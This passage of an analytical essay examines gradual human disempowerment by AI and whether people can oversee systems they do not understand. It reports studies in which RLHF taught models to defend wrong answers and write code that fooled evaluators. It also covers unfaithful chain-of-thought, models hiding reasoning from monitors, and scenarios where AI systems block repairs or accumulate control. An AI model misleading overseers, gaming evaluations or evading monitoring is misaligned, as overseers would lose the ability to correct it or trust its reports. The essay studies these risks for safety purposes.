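*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a related danger that depends less on the goals of AI systems. It distinguishes two ways people influence the economy, culture and the state. One is explicit control, such as voting and choosing what to buy. The other comes from the fact that all three need people to function. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers, so they have reasons to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and content. Those reasons weaken as AI replaces human labour and thought.

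The distinction helps explain why understanding might matter less than it seems. Voters have to know something about a government to control it by voting. But a government that needs healthy soldiers has a reason to feed its population even if nobody in the population understands the budget. If the government stops needing soldiers, people lose that protection, and learning about it won't bring it back.

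One of the paper's examples is the rentier state, a country whose government lives mainly on income from oil or other resources. Such a government depends less on taxing its citizens, so it has less reason to listen to them. The example is useful evidence because it doesn't involve AI, although a rentier state still needs people to run it. A commenter on LessWrong wanted more concrete scenarios and evidence, but mentioned rentier states as one place where the paper gave some.

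In the later debate about the paper, one of its co-authors said that even terrible governments have mostly not starved or killed a large fraction of their citizens, and that this was because the economy could not run without them. Another reply argued that a worker who loses their savings can still earn a living, while a pensioner who loses their pension may starve. If everyone lives on investments or state payments, everyone becomes more like the pensioner.

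Kulveit and colleagues also distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Relatively disempowered people may be rich but have a shrinking share of influence, as in Shah's picture, while absolutely disempowered people may struggle to get what they need to live. The first could lead to the second, because people with little influence can't easily protect their wealth.

Noticing the problem may not be enough, because people would try to use one system to correct another, and they may have lost influence over both. Workers who lose their wages can ask the state for help, but by then the state may get most of its revenue from AI companies. Voters can demand a policy change, but AI systems may produce most of what they read about the policy.

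The paper's account of the state does include a loss of understanding. The paper predicts that politicians will consult AI systems about which laws to pass, how to write them and "what the law even is". Citizens who can't follow the law will find it harder to object to it. But a government could stop needing its citizens without the law becoming any more complicated, so the loss of understanding adds to the process rather than starting it.

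In an interview with Robert Wiblin, co-author David Duvenaud compared humanity to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. He said the aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and could "see what's happening", but mostly missed out on a giant new source of wealth. They clearly lost relative influence while still knowing the facts, but it is less clear that they understood where the changes would lead.

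Matthew Barnett used the same example against the paper in a comment on Kulveit's 2025 forum post about it. People don't generally regret the decline of the aristocracy, so Barnett asked whether a gradual and peaceful loss of human power might also be good from an impartial point of view. In this argument, Barnett accepts that a group can lose influence this way and disputes only that the loss must be bad. However, the aristocrats lost influence mainly to other people, so anyone who makes the comparison has to explain what would make AI systems similarly worthy successors.

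### Would truthful advisers be enough?

Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), the most detailed reply to the paper, gives understanding a much larger role. Davidson argues that the convincing versions of the story either involve misaligned AI or leave a small group of humans in power. He grants that human wages may disappear, but argues that people would still own capital, which AI systems could invest for them. If AI systems earned wages, competition might push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, and governments could tax those wages at more than 50%.

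Davidson finds it especially hard to see how the leaders of states and AI companies would lose power if researchers had solved alignment. These leaders could ask truthful, superintelligent assistants what would happen, and the assistants would warn them in time. Few people would have to agree on a response, and they would deal with one another repeatedly, so each would have a reason to keep their promises. Davidson guesses that a future in which all humans lose power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

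So Davidson's objection depends on leaders knowing what is coming and still being able to act on it. The paper's co-authors questioned both conditions in the comments. One agreed that truthful advisers might be enough, but asked why present-day leaders so often appoint bad advisers or listen to them. Davidson replied that advisers might well fail to give enough warning of a future merely much worse than it could have been, but he found it harder to believe that they would fail to warn of everyone's death. If he is right, relative disempowerment is easier to miss than absolute disempowerment.

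Another co-author described how leaders who fully understand the consequences might still give up power. A leader might accept a deal to be rich and powerful for a hundred years, after which an AI takes over their domain and does as it pleases. Leaders who care more about the distant future may have to make similar deals, because they need power now to have any later. Even well-informed leaders who all wanted to cooperate might fail to agree on how to divide the gains. Davidson objected that this scenario seemed to involve misalignment, since leaders could otherwise hand over to an AI that represented their interests. The co-author denied this and said people would face hard trade-offs and choose selfish, short-term goals.

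Kulveit separately questioned whether formal ownership gives people control. Britain's tax authority collects revenue in the King's name, but he has little say over the taxes or how the government spends them. Likewise, an AI system might serve the interests of a state or company rather than those of the person nominally in charge.

A commenter objected that British kings did not lose their power quietly or gradually. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I and later overthrew James II, and the French beheaded Louis XVI. After that, British monarchs gave up most of their remaining power because they understood their position very well. But if the commenter is right, they did so in large part because of the threat of violence, which makes the example more like an AI takeover than like gradual disempowerment.

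Davidson also tried to make the best case for the paper's conclusion. In his version, about twenty leading AI companies compete, and people can keep up only by using AI systems that divert more than 99% of the value they produce to their own goals. The systems aren't power-seeking. Anyone who wants to can see what is happening, but most people come to prefer AI systems that play down the danger, and they treat warnings as personal attacks. Some say the AI systems' goals are as good as any others. Davidson found this scenario coherent and more convincing than he had expected, though still unlikely on such a scale.

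In this version people do lose understanding, but they cause this themselves. They have access to the truth but stop wanting it, because it would make them look bad or cost them money. Their values may also change, since some of them no longer think that anything is being lost. A better explanation of the AI systems wouldn't help people who had chosen not to listen to it.

Zvi Mowshowitz was more pessimistic in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. He expected people to hand over power voluntarily even if developers had aligned AI systems with their users, and thought humans were unlikely to survive for long afterwards. Each transfer could be a sensible decision by someone who understood it, but together the transfers might be disastrous for everyone.

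### Costs that are hard to count

Ngo returned to the question of power in March 2026 with *Economic efficiency often undermines sociopolitical autonomy*, which doesn't discuss the gradual disempowerment paper but makes a parallel argument. He defines autonomy roughly as the ability to survive and pursue one's plans even when others are hostile. He argues that the longer-term benefits of autonomy are harder to count than the short-term gains from efficiency, so a person or country can make a series of profitable trades and end up dependent on someone else.

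Ngo gives the example of free trade. American companies moved much of their manufacturing abroad because it was cheaper, and by his account most of the American military's supply chains now depend on Chinese production. The companies saved money straight away, but the harm would become clear only in a conflict, when China could withhold the goods. Ngo thinks political power depends heavily on what would happen in the worst case, even if that case never occurs.

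Ngo describes people who know the facts but leave something important out of their reasoning. He suspects that many ordinary people intuitively grasp the value of autonomy, and that their view gets little attention because nobody has made it into a precise theory. This resembles Clarke's point that when a situation is ambiguous, the side with measurable evidence has an advantage. Residents of the powerless city might have known for years that they were becoming dependent on the police service, but still lost every budget debate to people who could say how much money the service saved.

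Several commenters said that economists already have ways to study commitments and social trust, so the gap between economics and politics is smaller than Ngo suggests. But even with a better theory of autonomy, his claim about AI would still hold if people had to give up too much to act on that theory. For example, a council that knew exactly how much its independence was worth might still decide to sell it.

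Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He argues that their account includes feedback that makes the danger worse but not feedback that would slow it down. He finds it implausible that societies would fail to reflect on what was happening to them, and expects the spread of AI to provoke major social conflict.

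In Jedlička's account, events depend on how people interpret their situation, whether or not they are right. If customers believe a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and the bank fails, even if it was sound. Similarly, people might rise up against AI before it has taken any control from them, or fail to act because they have decided it is harmless. Both understanding and misunderstanding can have an effect in his account, because either can start a political movement.

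Jedlička's criticism is reasonable for any forecast in which people only watch. It applies less well to *What failure looks like*, where much of the public pushes for reform but the reforms are mostly badly aimed. He argues that resistance could redirect events, not that it would always succeed. The Māori also resisted, after they had lost much of the land and power that would have helped them win.

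## Can people check results without knowing how they are produced?

To reform an institution, people first have to find out whether it is serving them, and they may be able to do that without knowing how it works. Anyone can confirm that 101 and 103 are factors of 10,403 by multiplying them, regardless of how the factors were found. If most results people care about were this easy to check, residents of the baffled city would lose little by not understanding their police service.

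Few results are that easy to check. The baffled city's household survey was accurate until the city used it to choose between police services, and then the service that made victims nervous of strangers scored best. People therefore need to judge AI systems by some method that developers haven't also used to shape them.

### Training feedback and deployment feedback

Ngo thought people would have a way to check results. In the 2021 discussion, he told Christiano that the whimper story conflated two types of measurement. "Type one" measurements are cheap enough to train a system on, while "type two" measurements are cheap enough to use for checking whether a deployed system is doing a good job. Training takes many judgements, so each has to cost very little, but people can spend far more on judging a finished system. Another participant guessed that deployment feedback could cost 1,000 to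 10,000 times as much as training feedback.

For example, developers might train a police service on how safe residents feel after a week, and the council might later pay for a survey and an audit. Ngo argued that the service wouldn't game the audit, even if it had learned to pursue good weekly ratings far into the future, because it had never trained on audits. He also counted the feedback that leads people to withdraw a system once they discover it does harm. He expected whole academic disciplines, with thousands of people working for years, to study the effects of the most powerful systems.

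Christiano found the distinction useful but expected a much smaller gap. He thought developers could realistically collect 10,000 historical examples of one-year plans and train on how they turned out. He thought they could also train a model to predict the slower judgements and use its predictions as quick feedback. He expected them to keep whichever training methods produced systems that did well in use, because deployment feedback is by definition their best estimate of whether a system does what they care about.

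Ngo replied that developers design training to serve their true goals, not to pass a later test. He argued that if deployment feedback follows those goals closely, it would be strange for a system to learn to satisfy the feedback and not the goals. Christiano answered that appearing to a human to achieve something is closely related to achieving it, but a system can still learn to do the first without the second.

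Christiano also thought that training and deployment feedback differed mainly in degree, while what people really want is a different kind of thing, which they can't even define cleanly. A system that generalises well may go from satisfying quick judgements to satisfying slow ones, but he saw no such reason to expect it to go from satisfying slow judgements to doing what people want.

Ngo drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the gap. He argued that the more the two kinds of feedback differ, the fewer motives would do well on both and still be bad by human standards. A system that simply follows instructions would do well on both. A system that seeks high ratings might too, but only if it sought a rather specific kind of rating that covered audits it had never encountered.

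Methods for judging deployed systems have since become richer, as Ngo expected. In *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, Schwettmann describes work at Transluce, which builds AI agents to investigate other AI systems. One of its tools turns a rough description of a behaviour, such as flattery, into a detailed procedure for finding it in large numbers of transcripts. Other agents search for situations that provoke the behaviour. Schwettmann also suggests using the results to build better reward signals for training. That could improve the systems, but it is also what Christiano predicted, since a measure that developers train on is no longer an independent check.

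### A week, a year and a century

Christiano illustrated the disagreement with a hypothetical case. Training feedback was people's judgement of a system after a week, and deployment feedback was their judgement after a year, but they really cared about their judgement after a century. Although he thought this case was much better than the actual situation, he still saw a significant chance of getting systems that did well for a year but not indefinitely.

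Suppose developers offer a city 1,000 police services that residents like after a week (the numbers are invented). 500 of them will still look good after a century. Another 400 hide crime, and a survey will expose them within the year. The last 100 cut crime by making the courts and the council depend on them, which residents will regret only decades later. A city that picks a service at random after a week has a 50% chance of a bad one. If it waits a year and discards the 400, the chance falls to 100 in 600, or about 17%. The survey helps this much because nobody used it in developing the services.

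Developers then change their methods until every service they offer passes the yearly check. The new methods may have turned the 400 that hid crime into honest services, leaving 100 bad ones in 1,000, or 10%. Or the methods may have turned those 400 into services that people take decades to regret, which makes 500 bad ones and puts the chance back at 50%. The surveys would look equally good in both cases. Someone could tell the two cases apart within the year only by knowing how the services got their results.

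Christiano thought the step from training to deployment feedback might be small. If training can cover tasks lasting from one second to one month, it already spans about six powers of ten, and extending it to two years adds only about one more. Ngo doubted that task length alone was a good guide. Reducing reported crime over a hundred minutes has very little to do with reducing it over ten years, so he didn't expect a system to carry such a narrow goal from the short task to the long one. Christiano replied that this didn't show which motive a system would learn, because following instructions and seeking high ratings are equally strange over long periods.

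Ngo and Christiano disagreed less than their argument suggests. Ngo preferred to ask whether a system that had done well for a year would become misaligned enough to cause disasters, rather than whether it would stay aligned forever. He thought a system would have to be very misaligned to plan systematically to deceive people. Christiano said he would argue to pessimists that the chance of a good outcome if people really tried was at least 25% or 50%, and to optimists that it was at most 50% or 75%. He wasn't sure that he and Ngo had a large quantitative disagreement.

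### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

Experiments can test some of this. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested what happens when developers train a model on human approval. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually means training a reward model to imitate people's ratings, then training a language model to get high scores from the reward model.

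In one task, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 people experienced in careful reading, who had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote a short program. Ten students who knew the programming language had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, and could write and run their own tests. The evaluators judged 250 questions per task without knowing whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

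| Task and training signal | Rise in approval | Mistaken judgements, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model built for the task | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Training hardly made the models more accurate, but it made them better at defending wrong answers, with more consistent arguments and more believable invented evidence. Evaluators of the programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds against 540), so laziness doesn't explain the result. The flaw lay in the training signal, since when Wen and colleagues instead trained models on whether answers were correct, accuracy improved and the remaining errors fooled people far less often.

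The programming task comes close to the case that Ngo and Christiano argued about. During training, the researchers rewarded the model when its program passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had found that people wrote about two simple tests per program. The evaluators later wrote their own tests, which the model had never seen, and incorrect programs still passed them. Fooling an easy check had carried over to one that took more effort, as Christiano would expect, but the researchers had designed the first check to resemble the second. The benchmark's own tests, an average of 34 per problem, still exposed the errors, as Ngo would expect of a check not used in training.

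The models were small, with about seven billion parameters. The evaluators had limited time and judged each answer only as right or wrong. People with a week to study each answer might have done much better.

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) extends this work to persuasion. Training models only on how far they shifted a recipient's beliefs substantially increased misaligned behaviour, including fabrication, some of it deceptive and some of it ordinary error. The researchers improved both the models' conduct and their persuasiveness by starting from a stronger model, giving it explicit guidance on strategy and adjusting the reward to account for how it persuaded. This is encouraging, but a reward can favour honest methods only if someone can tell them from dishonest ones.

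### Approving code that an AI wrote

Programmers who approve AI-written code are the most familiar case today of people accepting work they didn't produce. They can test what the code does or read it to see why it should work, and careful programmers do both.

In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, incorrect programs became harder to read after training. They had more complicated branching and fewer helper functions, the small named pieces that let a reader read a program one part at a time. Evaluators who couldn't follow the logic relied on their own tests, which the programs passed. In one example, the program written before training was neatly divided, so its error was easy to find. The program written after training passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier program.

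These evaluators first lost their understanding of how the code worked, then formed false beliefs about its results, as in the example of the two police services. Nobody had asked for unreadable code, but nothing in training rewarded clarity. Evidence from ten students can't show how common this is in professional work, where a team can refuse code it can't read.

Code is also unusually easy to check. A company can run thousands of tests, hide some from the AI system's developers, and withdraw a faulty release within minutes. For some programs, it can obtain a mathematical proof that the code meets a written specification, and a simple checking program can confirm the proof no matter who wrote it. The company then doesn't need to understand the code, but it still has to write the right specification. A payroll program may provably follow rules that leave out part-time staff. Nobody could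 write a specification that covered everything residents want from a police service.

Agents, AI systems that carry out a task over many steps, are harder to check. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) examined how people check them in three user studies. Participants using the existing display, a list of the agent's steps with summaries, missed small errors that had large effects. The researchers then built a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. With it, participants found errors faster and felt surer of their decisions, but were not meaningfully more accurate. The added confidence could be harmful if it leads people to stop checking sooner.

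### Does written reasoning show how a model reached its answer?

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If the text is accurate, it gives a reviewer the model's reasons for one decision, as Edwin Raymond's questions did in the New York cells. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) sets three conditions for accuracy. The text must be enough to determine the answer, it must include everything in the question that affected the answer, and the model must use it to reach the answer. A model could meet the first condition by choosing its answer directly from the question and then writing an argument that fits.

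To test whether a model's written reasoning shows how it reached its answer, researchers often add a hint to a question and check whether a model that follows the hint says so. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues found that reasoning models mentioned their reliance on hints less than 20% of the time. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes an Anthropic study in which Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes made up a plausible argument for an answer it had been given. The researchers could see this in the model's internal computations but not in its text. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) concludes that researchers have relied too readily on such text to learn what models "think".

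A finer test comes from Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, who measured how much each step of the reasoning mattered. Let *V(s)* be the probability that a model will reach its original final answer if it continues from point *s* in its reasoning. Let *Q(s, a)* be the same probability once it has added a further step *a*. The step's importance, or advantage, is

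*A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)*.

The researchers estimated these probabilities by having the model continue 50 times from each point. In one geometry problem, two steps read almost alike, each proposing to look again for a mistake. One made no difference, while the other uncovered a wrong sign and raised the probability from about 52% to about 94%.

Du and colleagues counted a step as consequential if they were at least 95% confident that it moved the probability by more than ten percentage points. Only 1.8% of steps in the main test set met this standard. They then asked other AI models to pick out those steps from the text alone. The best model without special training scored about a ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allowed. Models trained for the task reached roughly half of that maximum when the final answer was wrong, but only 10% to 20% of it when the answer was right. So the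 text helped somewhat in finding where an argument went wrong, but very little in finding what made it succeed.

They also added a hint to moral questions, which reduced the share of responses containing at least one consequential step from 58% to 15%. Most of the reasoning after a hint therefore had no measurable effect on the answer, whether or not it mentioned the hint.

The experiments used small open models, mostly on mathematics. The readers were also AI models, so people might do better or worse. A logically necessary step can also have no advantage if the model would nearly always have taken it anyway. Du and colleagues cite earlier evidence that written reasoning tends to be faithful when a model can't do the task without it. This matters for oversight because a dangerous plan might be too complicated for a model to work out without writing down its reasoning.

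That protection seems to be weakening. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

### Looking inside the model

If people can learn less from a model's text, they have more reason to examine its computations. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand neural networks completely, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that the team now prioritizes work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as finding out why a model misbehaved.

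The change came while research on the parts themselves was producing encouraging results. A neuron in a language model is a unit that produces a single number. Researchers had long believed that many neurons mix unrelated concepts, so they trained additional models to separate the concepts. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a computation can be described about as compactly in terms of neurons as in terms of the separated concepts. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons contribute to a model's output and found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

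The boldest claim is in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, where Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, proposes as a working hypothesis that researchers can now understand most neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports that neurons are sparse, easy to describe briefly and predictable. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, by the forum writer testingthewaters (2026), reports that switching off the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one type of model increased its prediction error by only 2.9%. The writer admired the work but pointed out that outsiders can't tell whether the techniques apply to the leading companies' private designs, though at least some of the techniques probably do.

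A person could know what each neuron does and still not know why a plan should succeed, just as a tenant can understand every word of a lease without seeing what they are agreeing to.

Auditing is a more practical test, because an auditor only has to find out whether something is wrong. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap studied models that researchers had trained to have hidden behaviours. Comparing each neuron with its counterpart in the model before that training helped an auditor find what had changed. Neurons also detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than detectors trained on labelled examples.

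Shone and Dunlap also examined "unlearning", in which developers train a model to forget hazardous knowledge. Developers can test this by asking the model questions and seeing whether its answers get worse. For most of the methods tested, the knowledge appeared to be hidden rather than removed. A developer who judged by the answers would have approved the model, and examining its neurons helped show why that would have been a mistake. This is good evidence that knowing how a model works can reveal problems that an ordinary check of its results misses, although more searching questions might have revealed this one too.

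A method that detects planted faults may not detect faults that arise by accident. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity and had scored almost perfectly on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs. It did little better than guessing on their own models, which had learned to mislead people through ordinary training. They tested one kind of detector in 2024, so the result may not hold for today's tools. But those tools would need to pass the same test before a city could rely on them to audit its police service.

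### Can AI help people judge?

In his comment on *What failure looks like*, Rohin Shah suggested that people could use AI to reason better. He somewhat expected even the problem in Part I "to be solved by default" this way, because this use of powerful AI was a natural one and Christiano himself had been promoting it. If Shah is right, people could get better at judging AI systems as the systems get better at producing things that need judging.

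Carl Shulman had a similar hope, that people would use fairly well-aligned systems to build better ones. Another commenter, SoerenMind, wrote that such systems might aim at the wrong thing when people asked them to solve alignment. SoerenMind thought the plan would most plausibly work if the systems produced solutions that people could check, but in that case supervising AI would be relatively easy anyway. John Maxwell, also a commenter, suggested choosing actions that a wide variety of measurements predict will work, so that a trick would have to distort all of them. That would help most if the measurements had different weaknesses.

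Debate is one way to strengthen judgement without assuming that any single AI is honest. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, which is meant to give each a reason to expose the other's errors, and a less knowledgeable judge decides between them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 507 people across five experiments. The questions were about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, and each question had one true and one false answer. Participants chose an answer, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

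Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a separate group, a single AI adviser argued for one answer, which was false in half the sessions. Accuracy in that group went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which could easily be chance, while people's confidence rose. Combining the votes of several people who had read a debate, with more weight given to confident voters, gave the best result, an increase from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards added nothing.

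These gains are real but modest. The people who read debates began below the 50% that random guessing would score, partly because the researchers had recruited about half their judges from people with mistaken general beliefs about the topic. The debates were short and about facts, not long plans. The researchers wrote the answers themselves and didn't have experts verify them. Earlier studies that Carro and colleagues review had mixed results, and debate helped most reliably when the debaters had information that the judge lacked.

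AI judges benefited much less from debate. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. When several copies of one model deliberated as a panel, a minority with the right answer switched to the majority's answer more often than a minority with the wrong one did. Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern. Christiano expects AI systems to do most of the monitoring of other AI systems, so the panel results are a reason to build the monitors from more than one model.

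Developers have also begun to use debate in training, which brings back the problem that training selects for whatever the judge rewards. According to Carro and colleagues, Kenton and colleagues found in 2026 that models trained with debate exploited flawed rewards less than models trained with a standard method. Wells and colleagues found in the same year that debate training improved accuracy in mathematics, but debaters also learned to exploit a weak AI judge.

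### Does an AI explainer restore understanding?

Residents who don't understand their city's police service could ask a second AI system to explain it. The risk is that they would trust a wrong explanation. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, people who heard from a single adviser could not tell whether it was arguing for the truth, so listening to it made them more confident but no more accurate. A real explainer would presumably be right more than half the time, but residents would still need a reason to believe it in the cases that matter.

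An explanation gives people understanding of their own to the extent that they can use it to make a prediction and check it. For example, an AI can describe when a certain neuron will become active, and researchers can test the description on new text, as Tigges and colleagues did, without having to trust the AI. Similarly, if the explainer attributes a fall in robberies to extra patrols at the bus depot, the council can move the patrols for a month and count the robberies.

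Other explanations are too large for a person to check. The explainer might report that 4,000 contracts together prevent the courts from overruling the police service. A lawyer could check ten or a hundred of them, but would still have to trust the explainer about how they all fit together. Residents who accept the report are then trusting the explainer instead of the police service.

Moving trust from the police service to an explainer can still be worthwhile. Shareholders who can't follow a company's accounts rely on an auditor, whose record is easier for them to examine. An explainer could be simpler than the police service, come from a different developer and have a long history of explanations that people were able to test. But it would be a poor choice if the city picked it because residents found its explanations satisfying, since that would favour explainers that tell people what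 they already believe.

### What would settle the question?

A decisive experiment would need three judgements, each taking more effort than the last. Developers would train systems on the first and use the second to choose between training methods. Nobody would use the third until the end. Some developers would see only the systems' results, while others would also have interpretability tools, the systems' written reasoning and time to study why the systems' plans should work. Researchers would then repeat the experiment with increasingly capable systems.

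Ignorance of the workings would be mostly harmless for tasks of this kind if the developers who saw only results did as well as the others on the final judgement, even once the systems had become more capable than the people judging them. Ngo's confidence in deployment feedback would then look justified. If the systems built by the developers who saw only results kept improving on the middle judgement but fell behind on the final one, and the other developers' systems did not, knowledge of the workings would have made the difference. If both groups fell behind, that would mean the available tools for studying the workings were too weak to help.

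Wen and colleagues ran something like the half of this experiment in which people check only results, using a reward that was easy to compute, human judgements and an answer key. None of their evaluators had tools for examining the models, so the study had no comparison group that did.

The hardest part would be finding a task whose final judgement takes long enough to matter. Researchers could ask systems to plan for a city as it stood in 1920 and judge the plans by what historians know about the following century. But no one can observe what would have happened under a plan the city never adopted, and the answers from a model trained on history books might reflect which real plans turned out badly.

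## Which loss does the story's conclusion need?

An experiment like that could measure how much people lose by judging AI systems only on their results. Whether the whimper story would end differently if people understood more is a separate matter, because its conclusion contains three claims:

- No moment comes when people agree that things have gone wrong.
- Attempts at repair fail.
- People permanently lose their influence over where society goes.

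Christiano writes tentatively that there "may not be" a point at which a consensus recognises the problem, but he presents the loss of influence as the way the story ends.

For each claim, one can ask which kinds of understanding people would have to lack for it to be true, and which lack would be enough on its own. The answers can differ. A flat battery is enough to stop a car from starting, but it isn't necessary, because an empty tank would also stop it.

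### Why might people never agree that things have gone wrong?

The story's conclusion follows if people lack either knowledge of the world or knowledge of their own values, so neither loss is necessary. Most residents of the uninformed city think crime has fallen by 60%, so they have no reason to agree that policing has failed. Residents of the undecided city can look up all 900 crimes and still can't say whether the city is worse off.

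Not knowing how a system works isn't enough by itself to support the story's conclusion, at least for harm that has already happened. Residents of the baffled city want fewer crimes and can compare their survey with the police figures, so they can agree that the service has failed without being able to explain how. That ignorance may be enough for harm still to come. If nobody knows why the service is signing contracts with the courts, residents can't tell whether to worry about the contracts.

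Even people who lack none of the three kinds of understanding might never reach a clear moment of agreement. Suppose the share of crimes that victims report falls steadily from 100% to 44% over ten years, or 5.6 percentage points a year. A resident who won't accept anything below 90% objects before the end of the second year. A neighbour who will accept anything above 50% objects near the end of the ninth. Both know the facts and what they want. Everyone may agree by the tenth year, but no single event will mark the change, and the early objectors will have been in the minority for seven years.

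### Why might repairs fail?

To repair a police service, people have to notice a fault, decide what they want instead, find a change that would achieve it, and get that change made. They need knowledge of the world to notice the fault and knowledge of their values to decide what they want. Knowing how the service works helps them find a change, though they can also use trial and error. They need power to get the change made.

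A gap at any of these points can stop a repair, but some gaps do more damage than others. People who don't know the facts never start one. People who are unsure of their values can still fix whatever everyone dislikes, such as officers who threaten witnesses. People who don't understand the workings can replace one service with another, but this only works until the city ends up choosing services that distort the survey. People without power can't repair anything, however much they know, so repairs can fail without any kind of ignorance.

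*What failure looks like* gives both kinds of reason. Repair becomes "too challenging for human reasoning", mostly because people don't know how the systems work. Later, millions of systems oppose large-scale repairs, and they could do so in full view of people. *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* (2026), about artificial superintelligence, takes up the second possibility. It contrasts its scenarios with one by Andrew Critch, in which every automated business looks acceptable to deploy and governance falls behind because commerce has become too fast and opaque. In the paper's own scenarios, people can recognise that the AI systems' goals are bad and their methods dangerous, but the response may still be inadequate.

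### Does losing influence require ignorance?

Residents of the powerless city keep all their understanding but lose their influence, so the loss of influence doesn't require ignorance either. Christiano came close to saying this in an exchange with the economist Robin Hanson, who replied to the essay in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* on the blog Overcoming Bias. Hanson described a familiar worry that AI systems might earn more than people, save, and eventually control most capital. He thought Christiano feared something else, which economists call agency failure, where people who hire an agent may get less of what they want, partly because they can't see everything the agent knows and does.

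In a comment on Overcoming Bias, Christiano quoted his closing sentences about lost influence and wrote that he didn't think this outcome differed much from one where AI systems collectively control most capital. Hanson answered that the essay was clearly about agency failures, since it discussed subtle persuasion and people getting what they measure instead of what they want. Christiano was defending the story's ending, while Hanson was describing how the story reaches it. AI systems could come to own most capital without hiding anything, so Christiano's comment implies that ignorance isn't essential to the ending.

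Ignorance alone could also produce a permanent loss, but only if the ignorance were permanent. Suppose a hotel owner could dismiss her manager at any time but doesn't know he is diverting the profits. If she never finds out, he could continue for forty years. But if a bank statement reveals the diversion in the tenth year, she gets her influence back. Anyone who thinks that lost knowledge makes the story's ending permanent has to explain why people would never find out what was happening.

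One explanation is that each loss makes the next harder to prevent. *Disempowerment spirals as a likely mechanism for existential catastrophe* describes this feedback loop, in which a threat weakens someone's ability to respond to that same threat. The hotel manager might use the diverted profits to hire the accountant who prepares the owner's statements. But he might also use them to hire lawyers she can't afford to fight, and then the spiral would continue even if she knew everything.

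### Restoring understanding one kind at a time

We can test these answers on the invented city. We start with residents who have lost all three kinds of understanding, then restore them, first one at a time and then in combination. To keep power separate from understanding, we assume that the council can dismiss the service by an ordinary vote in every case but the last.

| Understanding restored | Do residents agree that something is wrong? | Can they repair the service? | Do they steer policing? |
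|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | In name only |
| World | About the figures, but not about the city | Hardly, with no clear goal and no explanation | In name only |
| Workings | No, though engineers are suspicious | They can change rules but can't tell whether it helps | In name only |
| Values | No, since the reports look good | No, since they see nothing to repair | In name only |
| World and workings (undecided city) | No | Only faults that everyone dislikes | Partly |
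| World and values (baffled city) | Yes | By replacement, while the survey stays reliable | For a while |
| Workings and values (uninformed city) | No, though sceptics can point to odd rules | Partly, by guesswork | Partly |
| All three | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| All three, but no power to dismiss the service (powerless city) | Yes | No | No |

Restoring only people's knowledge of their values may make things worse. Residents who had been uneasy now realise that they want less crime, look at the 400 reports, and conclude that they are getting it.

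Residents agree that something is wrong only when they have both the facts and settled values. Knowledge of the workings doesn't produce that agreement here, but it allows a repair that doesn't depend on an uncorrupted survey. Once residents have all three kinds of understanding, the outcome depends on whether the council can dismiss the service.

The residents of the powerless city lose their influence as completely as people do in Christiano's story, but they don't go out with a whimper. They can all see what has gone wrong, and they probably protest. For the loss to be quiet, they would also have to lack facts, be unsure what they want, or disagree among themselves.

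The "yes" for a city with all three kinds of understanding assumes that residents' values are similar enough for them to agree. But people can be quite certain of their values and still want opposite things.

### What if people knew all the facts?

Restoring knowledge of the world removes one of the story's premises. Christiano starts from the observation that people find it easier to pursue goals they can easily measure. If residents knew about every crime as it happened, actual crime would be as easy to measure as reported crime. Developers could train the service on actual crime, and it would gain nothing by making the report form longer. The figures would include the 500 crimes that are missing in the story. Likewise, an investor who could see exactly what her money did would not need advisers to tell her.

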